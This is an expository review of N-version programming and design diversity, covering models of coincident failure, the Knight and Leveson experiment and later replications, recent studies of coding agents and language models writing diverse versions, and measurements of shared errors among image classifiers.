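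Littlewood and Miller found that when the processes are equally good, a system that needs only one working version should spread its versions as evenly as possible across them. With five versions and three processes, for example, two versions from process A, two from B and one from C are better than three from A and one each from B and C. They found no simple rule for a 2-out-of-3 vote, where mixing processes can increase failures.

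Managers would struggle to apply this advice precisely. Littlewood and colleagues point out that managers seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of different methods. Their knowledge usually covers the mistakes people make, but not how often those mistakes cause failures in use.

### Averages and actual pairs

Both models give averages over all the versions that teams might produce. A system contains one particular pair, which may be much better or much worse. An example from Littlewood and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. It has four possible programs:

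- Program 1 has a 10% chance of being the one a team writes. It fails on two inputs, with probabilities 0.001 and 0.0045.
- Programs 2 and 3 have chances of 20% and 40%. Both fail on the input with probability 0.0045 and on another with probability 0.004.
- Program 4 has a 30% chance. It fails only on an input with probability 0.0005, which the other programs handle correctly.

The expected pfd is 0.0058 for one version and 0.0037 for a pair, compared with 0.0000336 under independence. But none of the pairs that two teams could actually produce has a pfd of 0.0037:

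| Programs that the two teams write | Chance | Pfd of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Program 4 and any other | 42% | 0 |
| Any combination of 2 and 3 | 36% | 0.0085 |
| Program 1 and either 2 or 3 | 12% | 0.0045 |
| Program 4 twice | 9% | 0.0005 |
| Program 1 twice | 1% | 0.0055 |

The most likely outcome is a pair of versions that never fail on the same input, and the next most likely is a pair that is no better than either version alone. A buyer who knows only the average cannot tell which of these pairs the system contains.

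For two finished versions, Littlewood and colleagues give a formula of the same form, in which the pair's pfd is the product of the two pfds plus the covariance of their failures. This covariance now depends on which inputs the two programs get wrong, not on what other teams might have written. For versions A and B of the taxiway sign detector, it is 0.01 − 0.04 × 0.07 = 0.0072. Another pair from the same population could have a negative covariance. Eckhardt and Lee note that two versions with no failures in common do not refute the model, just as two heads in two tosses do not prove that a coin is biased.

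An average can also understate the benefit of diversity. In a hypothetical case from Littlewood and colleagues, adding a second version only halves the average pfd, from 0.001 to 0.0005. But the pfd that a buyer can rely on with 99% confidence improves tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001. This could happen if good versions tended to share the same few faults, while the extra faults in bad versions were scattered over different inputs. The second version would then mainly protect the buyer against an unusually bad first one.

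Engineers also cannot use the models to calculate the reliability of a new system, because estimating θ(x) for even one input would take many separately written programs, and a real project has two or three. Under the models, two versions with pfds of 0.001 do not necessarily make a pair with a pfd of 0.000001. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the reliability of the pair itself.

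### Where shared difficulty comes from

The models do not explain why many programs fail on a particular input. One common reason is a flawed specification. If the specification is wrong and every team follows it, every version will fail on the affected inputs (their difficulty is 1), and adding versions will not help. If it is ambiguous or incomplete, each team has to guess, and several may make the same wrong guess.

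Specification faults also tend to survive testing. Bishop describes the KFK experiment, in which programmers wrote three versions of a reactor shutdown program in three languages from one specification. Only 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing were related to it. Design and coding faults tended to be found earlier.

Project procedures can also introduce shared faults. In a UCLA flight-control experiment with six versions, each written in a different language, two of the 93 faults were shared faults related to the specification. Bishop attributes them to illegible text and a failure to act on a change to the specification.

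Programmers also make similar mistakes when the specification is sound, as Bishop notes of the faults in Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) attributes this to the inherent difficulty of the problem. In the experiments it cites, the probability of failure on demand was on average one or two orders of magnitude lower for a diverse pair than for a single version, a smaller improvement than if the versions had failed independently.

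Two versions can fail on the same inputs because of different mistakes. Bishop gives an example from a NASA experiment with programs that calculated acceleration from several sensors. One module identified faulty sensors so that the rest of the program could ignore them. A fault in this module could make a program use too many sensors or too few, and either error gave a wrong result. Both errors were likely when a sensor changed from working to faulty, so programs with dissimilar faults failed in bursts at the same time.

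Testing can also make versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. If both teams use the same tests, for example, both versions will keep the faults that those tests cannot reveal.

### Measurements on pairs of faults

Bishop and Pullen measured how strongly individual faults depend on each other. They used early versions of the programs from the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), in which teams in England, Norway and Finland had each written a reactor protection program. The researchers modified the programs so that they could switch each fault on separately. They then measured how often each fault caused a failure on its own and how often each pair of faults caused failures on the same input. Bishop's review defines the *dependency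 factor* as:

D = P(both fail) / (P(first fails) · P(second fails))

A factor of 1 means that failures are independent, a higher factor means that they coincide more often than they would by chance, and a lower factor means less often. The PODS factors ranged from strong positive to strong negative dependence, and Bishop plots them on a scale from 0.001 to 10,000. The extremes lay well outside the 95% confidence limits for independence, so they were unlikely to be due to sampling error. But the factors describe pairs of known faults in unfinished programs, so they do not show how often finished programs would fail together.

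The strongly negative pairs arose because the faults affected similar functions with an output of 0 or 1, and one program's fault always produced a wrong 1 while the other's always produced a wrong 0. A wrong 1 is possible only when the right answer is 0, and a wrong 0 only when it is 1, so the two faults could never cause a failure on the same input.

Most of the strongly positive pairs involved known specification faults. But some clusters of fault pairs had high, nearly identical factors even though the faults, the data they used and their failure rates had little or nothing in common. Bishop traced two of these clusters to *error masking*, in which later steps of a calculation hide an earlier error.

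The output came from an OR gate, a logical step that gives 1 if any of its inputs is 1. On a hypothetical train, the doors must stay locked if the train is moving or if there is no platform beside it. Version A has a 1% chance of wrongly calculating that the train is moving, and version B independently has a 1% chance of wrongly calculating that there is no platform. Neither error changes the output when the doors should be locked anyway, so the errors matter only when the doors should be unlocked, which is 10% of the time.

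Each version's output is therefore wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Both outputs are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, ten times the 0.000001 expected if the outputs failed independently. Bishop calls this a "shutter" effect, because the OR gate hides and exposes errors in both versions at the same times.

For independent internal errors, the dependency factor is approximately 1/P₀, where P₀ is the probability that the correct output is 0. In the train example this is 1/0.1 = 10. The error rates do not appear in the formula, which explains why unrelated faults had such similar factors. The train example is also a case of varying difficulty, since the difficulty is 0 while the gate hides the errors and 0.01 while it exposes them. The same calculation applies to the earlier example, where failures were possible on only 1% of inputs and coincided 100 times as often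 as independence predicted.

Many other operations can mask errors. A program that takes the larger of two numbers is unaffected by a mistake in the smaller one, unless the mistake makes it the larger. An IF statement masks errors in the branch it does not use. Knight and Leveson's missile-launch problem contained many OR gates, and Bishop's analysis indicates that masking alone could have produced dependency factors of 10 to 100 in their experiment. He suggests that it may have been close to a worst case for this effect. The NASA programs did mainly arithmetic, which leaves little scope for masking, but many of them still failed together because their programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem.

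## Experiments with many versions of one program

The models of shared difficulty predict that separately built versions will tend to fail together, but not how often. Researchers have tried to measure this by having many people, and recently many AI coding agents, write the same program, then running all the versions on the same inputs. Every version in these experiments is a conventional program that makes its decisions without a trained model, even if an AI wrote it. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about systems controlled by a neural network.

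### The launch-interceptor programs

Knight and Leveson tested failure independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Some earlier researchers had assumed independence, and in two experiments they treated an output as correct whenever both programs agreed on it, so they could easily have missed an error that both programs made.

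The program in Knight and Leveson's experiment decides whether an anti-missile system should fire. It receives up to 100 radar points and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the answers according to rules supplied with the input. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results, made up of 240 intermediate results and the final launch decision.

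Twenty-seven students wrote the program in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. An earlier experiment with three versions had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to the students. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions by email. They also supplied a function for comparing numbers with limited precision, so that rounding would not cause correct programs to produce different outputs.

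A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Each program was given a different set of tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests in the earlier project. They counted a failure if any of the 241 results differed or if the program stopped with an error. In real use, most radar scans look like the one before, and only unusual ones test the program. If an unusual scan came every ten minutes, a million would take about twenty years.

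The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. The worst failed 9,656 times. But the failures overlapped:

| Versions that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

That makes 1,255 tests on which at least two versions failed. Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect if the 27 versions failed independently. In that case, the probability that no version fails on a test is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is each version's observed failure rate. They also calculated the probability that exactly one version fails, and subtracted both from 1 to get the probability that two or more fail. The expected number was a little under 130 in a million tests. The actual number was about ten times as high, 100.51 standard deviations above the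 prediction. A gap of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

The pairs behind this total differed widely. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them too, so adding version 20 to version 8 would not have prevented any failures. Version 22, the worst version, shared only 15 failures with version 6, compared with the 11 expected if the two had failed independently.

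Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and by their preliminary count about half involved two or more programs. The unshared faults included ordinary slips, such as typing `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, which caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults were usually more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes near zero. For example, the cosines of 0 and 0.001 radians differ by only 0.0000005. Others forgot one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line, where the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail on 231 tests, including all 37 on which it made another program fail. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and computer arithmetic, not to the specification.

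### The dispute with Avizienis and his students

Avizienis and his former students at UCLA, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quote these objections and answer each one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly objected that Knight and Leveson had not really used N-version programming. Avizienis held that the method requires a coordinating team that formally reviews the versions as well as answering questions. He wrote that the experiment had measured only the quality of a "casual programming process". Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition and the practice of earlier UCLA experiments. Their students worked separately, some 3,000 miles apart, yet the shared failures involved programs from both universities.

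The critics also considered 200 acceptance tests far too few. According to Knight and Leveson, those tests only screened programs that the students had already tested themselves, and the resulting average failure rate of 0.0007 was much lower than any published for the UCLA programs. More testing might not have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures.

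Another objection was that the launch program was too small. Its specification was 6 pages long and one student needed only 327 lines of code, whereas UCLA's flight-control experiment had a 64-page specification and programs of at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson answer that the programs in both experiments were tiny by industrial standards. They add that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms, variables and intermediate values, which left the teams less room to differ. This reply is good by Avizienis's own standard, since he wants specifications to state what a version must do without suggesting how.

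Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of its versions were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed and the voter could detect the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output has still failed to do its job. As with the speed-limit signs, the right definition depends on whether the system has a safe state to fall back on. The choice of definition made no difference in this experiment, because voting on each of the 241 results separately gave the same figures.

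Finally, the critics said their own results were different, citing the small number of identical faults in UCLA's flight-control programs. Knight and Leveson replied that the number of identical faults does not show how often failures coincide. UCLA had published no failure rates for these programs, so nobody could test whether their failures were independent.

The evidence favors Knight and Leveson's side of the argument about independence. A NASA group that included Kelly later collected the same kind of data from 20 other programs and also rejected independence. Voting still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's own programs. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for a vote of three, which is about 18 times lower. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million tests, but shared failures made its failure rate more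 than 30 times higher than that. Knight and Leveson neither showed nor claimed that voting is useless. They warned against relying on N-version programming in critical systems whose reliability analysis assumes independence.

### Reactor, navigation and landing programs

Experiments on other problems found both larger and smaller gains. The PODS reactor project had only three programs, but the programmers were experienced and the quality control was good. Bishop reports that the teams found seven faults when they ran the finished reactor protection programs against each other, all caused by gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Five of the faults affected a single program and two affected a pair. He indicates that the improvement in reliability was close to the prediction for independent failures.

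PODS also showed that extra versions can be useful before they go into service. In *back-to-back testing*, engineers run several versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement, so they don't have to work out the correct outputs in advance. In a re-run of PODS, this method found 31 of 33 faults. A further cross-check found that the supposedly perfect original programs shared a fault caused by an incorrect acceptance test. For the launch-interceptor programs, back-to-back testing found 18 of 27 faults, as many as more laborious methods found. Bishop suggests that it did worse there partly because the researchers counted a fault as detected only if a majority vote exposed it. Such a vote marks the correct program as faulty when the other two are wrong in the same way.

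NASA sponsored the 20-version experiment in 1985, and Eckhardt and colleagues reported it in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Pairs of graduate students at four universities wrote the programs described earlier, which calculate acceleration from eight sensors. According to Bishop, voting among three versions reduced failures only about fourfold on average compared with a single version, mainly because the teams shared misunderstandings. Between 60% and 80% of the possible trios, depending on the operating mode, masked every failure, but a tenth of them reduced failures by 20% or less. Knight and Leveson's reply lists more favourable figures from an earlier report on the same programs, 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, which would be a thirtyfold gain. Bishop describes the fourfold figure as statistically unbiased, so it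 is the safer one to use.

*Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, a further analysis of the 20 programs, compared voting with recovery blocks. Recovery blocks improved reliability more, but only if their acceptance tests failed independently of the programs, which was the assumption that worried Melliar-Smith most.

*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) describes a project in which students programmed the NASA problem again 17 years later. In 2002, undergraduates in Hong Kong, working in 34 teams, wrote the program in C from a corrected specification. Each program had to pass about 1,200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty of the programs never failed on these inputs. The other four failed on 618, 2,760, 2 and 1,351 of them.

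Only two pairs failed together, and both included version 34, a badly written program in which the students had typed in some results by hand to suit a particular test. Versions 22 and 34 failed together on 25 inputs, where independence predicts 8, and versions 29 and 34 failed together on 32, where it predicts 37. Across all pairs, the total was 57, compared with about 63 under independence. Knight and Leveson's pooled test would therefore not have rejected independence here, even though one pair clearly failed together more often than chance would explain.

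Some mistakes appeared in both experiments, although the decade, country and programming language differed. Eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams forgot to reduce the sensor readings to 12 bits. Both groups also made many shared errors in the display module, which was one of the easiest parts, and Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers gave it too little attention. Shared faults therefore do not necessarily mean that a problem is hard. The division-by-zero errors of 1985 did not recur in the Hong Kong experiment, possibly because programming courses now teach students to guard against them.

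The Iowa/Rockwell study offers the best support for Avizienis's view that a stricter process reduces shared faults. Lyu and He (1993), in *Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm*, had 40 students in 15 teams write a program for landing an airliner automatically. The specification was revised from a real one, and the teams asked about 11 questions each, compared with 150 in the NASA experiment. Bishop's figures cover 12 of the programs. After a first acceptance test, three versions voting together failed, on average, about 13 times less often than one version. The factor rises to about 58 if the calculation includes the voting system's ability to correct a version that has gone wrong. No fault appeared in more than two programs, and no faults from the specification remained after acceptance testing. But the study changed the problem and the amount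 of testing along with the process, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the process.

### Why voting gains most when the versions are good

Bishop offers a simple way to estimate how often a vote will mask every failure. Suppose each version has a probability p of containing no faults. A vote of three is certain to be right on every input if at least two of its versions are fault-free, which happens with probability:

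p²(3 − 2p)

At p = 0.5, the probability of a fault-free majority among three versions is also 0.5, so voting is no better than using a single version. At p = 0.3 it drops to 0.22, which is worse than a single version. Above 0.5 voting helps, but only slightly at first. If the probability q that a version has a fault is small, the probability of a faulty majority is about 3q², so voting reduces the risk by a factor of roughly 1/(3q). That factor is a little over 3 when one program in ten is faulty, and over 30 when one in a hundred is. Bishop concludes that diversity gives the most confidence when the software is already unlikely to contain faults, and that it cannot replace careful quality control.

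The table shows the results of applying the formula to the experiments, counting a version as fault-free if it showed no fault in testing. The last column gives the average failure rate of a single version divided by the average failure rate of a vote among three versions.

| Experiment | Fault-free versions | p²(3 − 2p) | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch interceptor, 1986 | 6 of 27 | 13% | about 18 times |
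| NASA navigation | 10 of 20 | 50% | about 4 times |
| Iowa/Rockwell landing, first acceptance test | 7 of 12 | 62% | about 13 times |
| Hong Kong navigation | 30 of 34 | 96% | about 450 times |

(Bishop prints 68% for the Iowa/Rockwell programs, which does not match 7 out of 12. The Hong Kong gain follows from the shared failures that Cai and colleagues list: an average trio would fail on about 0.3 inputs in 100,000, compared with 139 for an average version.)

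The launch-interceptor programs gained far more than the formula suggests because the formula assumes that any two faulty versions can defeat the vote, while most pairs of faulty programs seldom failed together. Bishop also tries a more generous assumption. No single fault appeared in more than 4 of the 27 programs, so he treats the other 23 as harmless to the vote, which raises the chance of a good trio from 13% to 94%. That is probably too optimistic, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. For the NASA programs, the two assumptions give 50% and 84%, and the measured 60% to 80% lies between them.

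Voting among unreliable versions helps little, even when their failures are not strongly dependent. Knight and Leveson's reply mentions an early UCLA experiment in which 18 programs failed on an average of 27% of 100 test inputs, which may have been chosen to be difficult. A majority vote of three programs failed on 20%. If versions with a 27% failure rate had failed independently, the vote would still have failed on 18%.

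These experiments do not support a general assumption that versions fail independently, but voting reduced failures on average in all of them. The reduction ranged from almost nothing to a factor of several hundred, so an engineer cannot use the gain in one project to predict the gain in another.

### The same program written by coding agents

Hiring 27 programmers is expensive, but an AI coding agent can now write another version cheaply. A coding agent combines a language model with a harness, which is software that lets the model write files, run programs and correct its mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used such agents to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. They combined five harnesses with 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen, and had each combination write the launch-interceptor program once each in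 Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, 12 produced no usable program, 5 crashed and 4 gave wrong results.

The 48 programs then ran on one million random inputs, as in the original experiment. The comparison below is rough because the two teams used different reference programs and generated their inputs separately.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
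|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Mean failures of one version | about 700 | 387.44 |
| Tests on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same under independence | a little under 130 | 115.36 |
| Mean failures of a vote of three | about 40 | 130.99 |

The agents' programs were better on average than the students', but voting improved them by a factor of only 3, compared with about 18 for the students' programs. The gain was smaller because so many of the agents' faulty programs had the same failures. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these 121 pairs were programs from different agents or in different languages.

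Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to two conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 1 contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5. If the limit is 2, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points do not fit. Ron and colleagues stress ambiguity in the specification as a cause of shared failures, and they show that it caused them in two other conditions, which involve angles. The circle fault looks more like a mistake in geometry, of the kind that Knight and Leveson found among their students.

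Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 programs and calculated how each would have voted. Of these trios, 11,844 (68%) had no failures, compared with 27 of the 48 single programs (56%). Most of the successful trios, 10,296 of them, contained at least two programs that never failed, so their majority vote was always correct. Only the other 1,548 needed faulty programs to fail on different inputs.

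The remaining 5,452 trios did badly. No trio failed on more than 419 inputs, and the overall mean of 130.99 implies that those with any failures averaged about 416. A vote therefore tended either to remove every failure or to leave nearly all of the shared fault in place. Much of the fall in the mean also comes from one program, whose 10,469 failures are more than half of all failures by single versions. Without it, the mean for a single program would be about 173. Outvoting one very bad program is useful, but it is weak evidence of how well diversity protects against mistakes that many versions share.

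Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The results support that claim for a buyer who would otherwise pick a program at random. However, every program from OpenAI's Codex, one of the five harnesses, that passed the acceptance tests also completed the million inputs without a failure, so any one of them would have done better than the average trio. The experiment also covers only one well-known problem, with one program for each combination of model, harness and language.

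### Measuring independence across many problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 small problems from programming contests instead of a single problem. They asked twelve language models to solve each one in five programming languages, using three styles of prompt and five attempts for every combination. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed a few basic tests, then ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 20 edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows.

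If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests independently, they should share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 4 out of 10 tests should share 1.6 failures. If they share all four, they are 3 standard deviations above the prediction. Across all the programs, shared failures averaged 2.04 standard deviations above the prediction on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, which use extreme inputs. One weakness of this measure is that it assumes every test within a group is equally hard, so some of the excess reflects differences in difficulty between tests. However, those differences are also a real cause of coincident failures.

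The researchers then simulated majority votes, counting a program or a vote as correct on a problem only if it passed every test. On this measure, the average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. To judge whether such a gain is large or small, they define *redundancy effectiveness*:

redundancy effectiveness = actual gain from voting / gain expected if failures were independent

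A value of 1 means that voting improves reliability as much as it would if the versions were independent, and 0 means that voting doesn't improve it. The overall values were 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five. With five versions, voting raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, and the value of 0.44 implies that independent versions would have raised it to about 0.95.

| How the versions differ | Three versions | Five versions |
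|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made hardly any difference. The choice of models mattered too. Programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures and an effectiveness of 0.69 with five versions. For one pair of weak models, Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, a vote among five versions did worse than the single programs.

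Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and warn that programs can look more diverse than they are. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw because they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged in it. This finding can help someone improve the models, but it matters less for voting. As Knight and Leveson argued against UCLA's count of identical faults, a vote depends on which inputs each program gets wrong. Programs with the same flaw can still outvote each other's errors if the flaw makes them fail on different inputs.

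No combination of models was more reliable than the best model alone. Votes that combined GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-OSS reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. The study left out the largest models available, and contest problems are much smaller than most safety-critical software, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But comparing against the best single version matters for all of these experiments, because they report gains over an average version and a designer would rather use the best one.

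It is hard to know which version is best. A program as bad as the worst of Knight and Leveson's, which failed on almost 1% of inputs, has about a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests. A program that fails on 0.03% of inputs has about a 94% chance. If both pass, the buyer can't tell them apart, and a vote among three versions protects against having chosen the bad one. With enough further testing to distinguish them, the buyer could use the better program alone.

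## Making AI models differ and measuring what the difference gains

Separate teams of programmers can each write a version of conventional software, but a designer who wants several versions of a trained network has to vary the training process, the training data or the inputs. Each of these changes removes some shared causes of error but leaves others.

### What replaces separate programming teams

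Training starts from a network whose adjustable numbers, called *weights*, have random values. Software runs the network on labelled example images and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The easiest way to get a second version is to repeat the training from different random weights. The two networks end up with different weights and may classify borderline images differently. But they have the same structure and were trained on the same images, so they will probably share their worst weaknesses.

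A designer can make models differ more by changing their *architecture*, the arrangement of a network's layers and connections. For example, one architecture might lose small signs when it shrinks an image, while another keeps them. A designer can also use a different learning algorithm, or combine conventional networks with a transformer, as Afrin and Machida did. Rosales and colleagues applied the Littlewood–Miller model to this kind of diversity in work on corrupted images. Two different architectures may still do badly on the same blurred or noisy images.

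Two versions can also learn from different images, so that a gap in one collection does not affect both versions. Machida points out in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* that developers usually put all their data into the best model they can build. Splitting the images leaves each version with fewer examples and may make it less accurate. It also does not help with scenes missing from both halves. If a company collects all its images in a city where it never snows, neither version will learn about snow.

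The other methods vary the input. A second camera can help when glare or a passing truck blocks the first one's view. With one camera, software can shift the image, rotate it or add noise to it, then run the same model again. This can correct a borderline error, because a tiny change in an image sometimes changes a network's answer.

| What the designer changes | Shared cause of error removed | Shared causes left |
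|---|---|---|
| Random start | accidents of one training run | architecture, training images, labels, camera |
| Architecture or algorithm | weaknesses of one structure | training images, labels, camera |
| Training images | gaps in one collection | scenes missing from both collections, labelling rules, camera |
| Camera | dirt, glare or a blocked view at one position | the model and its training, fog or snow in both views |
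| Altered copy of the image | some borderline errors | almost everything else |

Labels are the easiest of these shared causes to overlook. Suppose the people who labelled the images did not count temporary No Entry boards as signs. Every network that learns from those labels will tend to ignore the boards, whatever its architecture. Labels serve the same purpose as a specification for programmers, so a mistake in them can affect every version. If the same people labelled the test images, testing may not reveal the mistake, because ignoring a temporary board counts as a correct answer. To remove this cause, the designer needs a separate group to label images from separately written instructions, and even then both groups may make the same omission.

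### Two models and two cameras

The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System* gives the example of a car with two cameras and two image classifiers for recognising a traffic light. The designer can run both models on one image, run one model on both images, or give each model its own image. Machida's *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019) gives formulas for the probability that both outputs are wrong under each design.

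Let f₁ and f₂ be the probabilities that model 1 and model 2 are wrong, and let model 1 be at least as good as model 2. Two measures describe how much their errors overlap:

- α, the measure of model diversity, is the share of model 1's errors that model 2 also makes on the same images.
- β, the measure of input diversity, is the probability that model 1 is wrong on the second image if it was wrong on the first.

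Low values mean high diversity. The probabilities that both outputs are wrong are:

two models, one image: α · f₁

one model, two images: β · f₁

two models, two images: f₁ · [β · α + (1 − β) · (f₂ − α · f₁) / (1 − f₁)]

In the last formula, f₁ is the probability that model 1 is wrong on its own image, and the square bracket is the probability that model 2 is then wrong on the other image. Model 1 would also get the other image wrong with probability β, in which case model 2 shares that error with probability α. Otherwise, model 1 would get the other image right, and the final fraction is the probability that model 2 gets it wrong.

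Machida's example uses two models that are each wrong 20% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the results are:

| Design | Calculation | Probability that all outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one image | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Two models, one image | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| One model, two images | 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Two models, two images | 0.275 × 0.2 | 0.055 |

(The paper also includes a shorter version of the last formula, which would give 0.06, but it does not follow from the longer one.) If the two outputs were independent, both would be wrong with probability 0.04.

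In this example, running copies of one model on two cameras is better than running two different models on one camera. A single-version design can beat a multi-version design if using different cameras helps more than using different models. Some other values of α and β would reverse the order.

According to the formulas, adding a second camera to a system that already has two models helps only if α is greater than f₂, that is, if model 2 is more likely than usual to be wrong where model 1 is wrong. If the models never fail on the same image, α is 0 and a pair that shares one camera never fails. With separate cameras, model 1 might be wrong about its image while model 2 is wrong about the other, so the probability that both are wrong rises from 0 to 0.03. This case is unlikely to matter much in practice, because trained models nearly always share some hard images.

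The formulas probably overstate the benefit of using two models and two cameras. They assume that if model 1 would get the second image right, that image is no harder for model 2 than any other image model 1 would get right. But both images show the same scene, and a traffic light in dense fog is hard to recognise from either camera. The formulas also weight every input equally, whereas a pfd depends on how often each input occurs in use. They don't cover false alarms.

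### Measured overlap between image classifiers

Machida also measured the overlap in experiments in 2019. In one, three models classified 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. A convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, made 109 errors. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, made 293, and a support vector machine, which separates categories with boundaries, made 296. All three had learned from the same 60,000 labelled images, so the experiment tests the effect of different algorithms, not different data sets.

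Another experiment compared the first network with two other architectures, a simpler one that made 155 errors and a deeper one that made 89. Machida also ran the first network on shifted, rotated and noisy copies of the digits. These counts give realistic values for α and β:

| Pair | Errors in common | Share of the smaller set of errors |
|---|---|---|
| First network and deeper network | 46 | 0.52 |
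| First network and simpler network | 56 | 0.51 |
| First network and support vector machine | 73 | 0.67 |
| First network and random forest | 82 | 0.75 |
| First network on original and shifted digits | 70 | 0.64 |
| First network on original and rotated digits | 76 | 0.70 |
| First network on original and noisy digits | 93 | 0.85 |

If their failures were independent, the first network and the deeper one would share about one error in 10,000 digits, but they share 46. Using both is still worthwhile if a system fails only when both are wrong, because it would then fail on 46 digits instead of the 89 that the deeper network gets wrong alone.

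Using a different algorithm helped less than using a different architecture in this experiment. The forest and the support vector machine are much less accurate than the network, and they misread most of the digits that it misreads, as well as many others. Algorithms that work in very different ways can therefore still fail on the same inputs.

Machida introduced two measures for groups of models. *Coverage* is the share of images that at least one model gets right, and *certainty* is the share that all of them get right. For the network, forest and support vector machine, coverage is 99.34% and certainty is 95.61%, while the best model alone gets 98.91% right. Adding a model can never lower coverage or raise certainty.

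High coverage does not make a vote reliable, because a vote can reject the one correct answer. The next table compares votes with single models, using Machida's counts for digits and for 2,520 Belgian traffic signs. A vote counts as failed whenever at least two models are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

| Images and models | Errors of the best model | Average errors of one model | Errors of the vote |
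|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, three algorithms | 109 | 233 | 193 |
| Digits, three network architectures | 89 | 118 | 90 |
| Traffic signs, three algorithms | 130 | 266 | 230 |
| Traffic signs, three network architectures | 130 | 178 | 149 |

In all four cases, the vote is more accurate than the average model but less accurate than the best one. If the three algorithms had erred independently on digits, the expected number of errors would have been about 15 instead of 193.

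According to Machida, a vote beats its best model only when the images that only the best model gets wrong outnumber those that it gets right and both others get wrong. The vote corrects the first group but gets the second group wrong. It corrects 20 errors and adds 104 for the three algorithms on digits, and corrects 26 and adds 27 for the three architectures. An engineer can check this condition on any labelled test set before choosing a voting system. Machida adds that a vote may still be worth using if nobody knows which model will be best in a new environment.

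Of the 45 Stop signs among the Belgian images, the first network missed 3, the deeper one missed 4, and the simpler one missed none, although it made the most errors overall. The first and deeper networks had two of these misses in common, so a majority vote would have missed those two signs even though the simpler network recognised them. A system that stopped the car whenever any network reported a Stop sign would have missed none.

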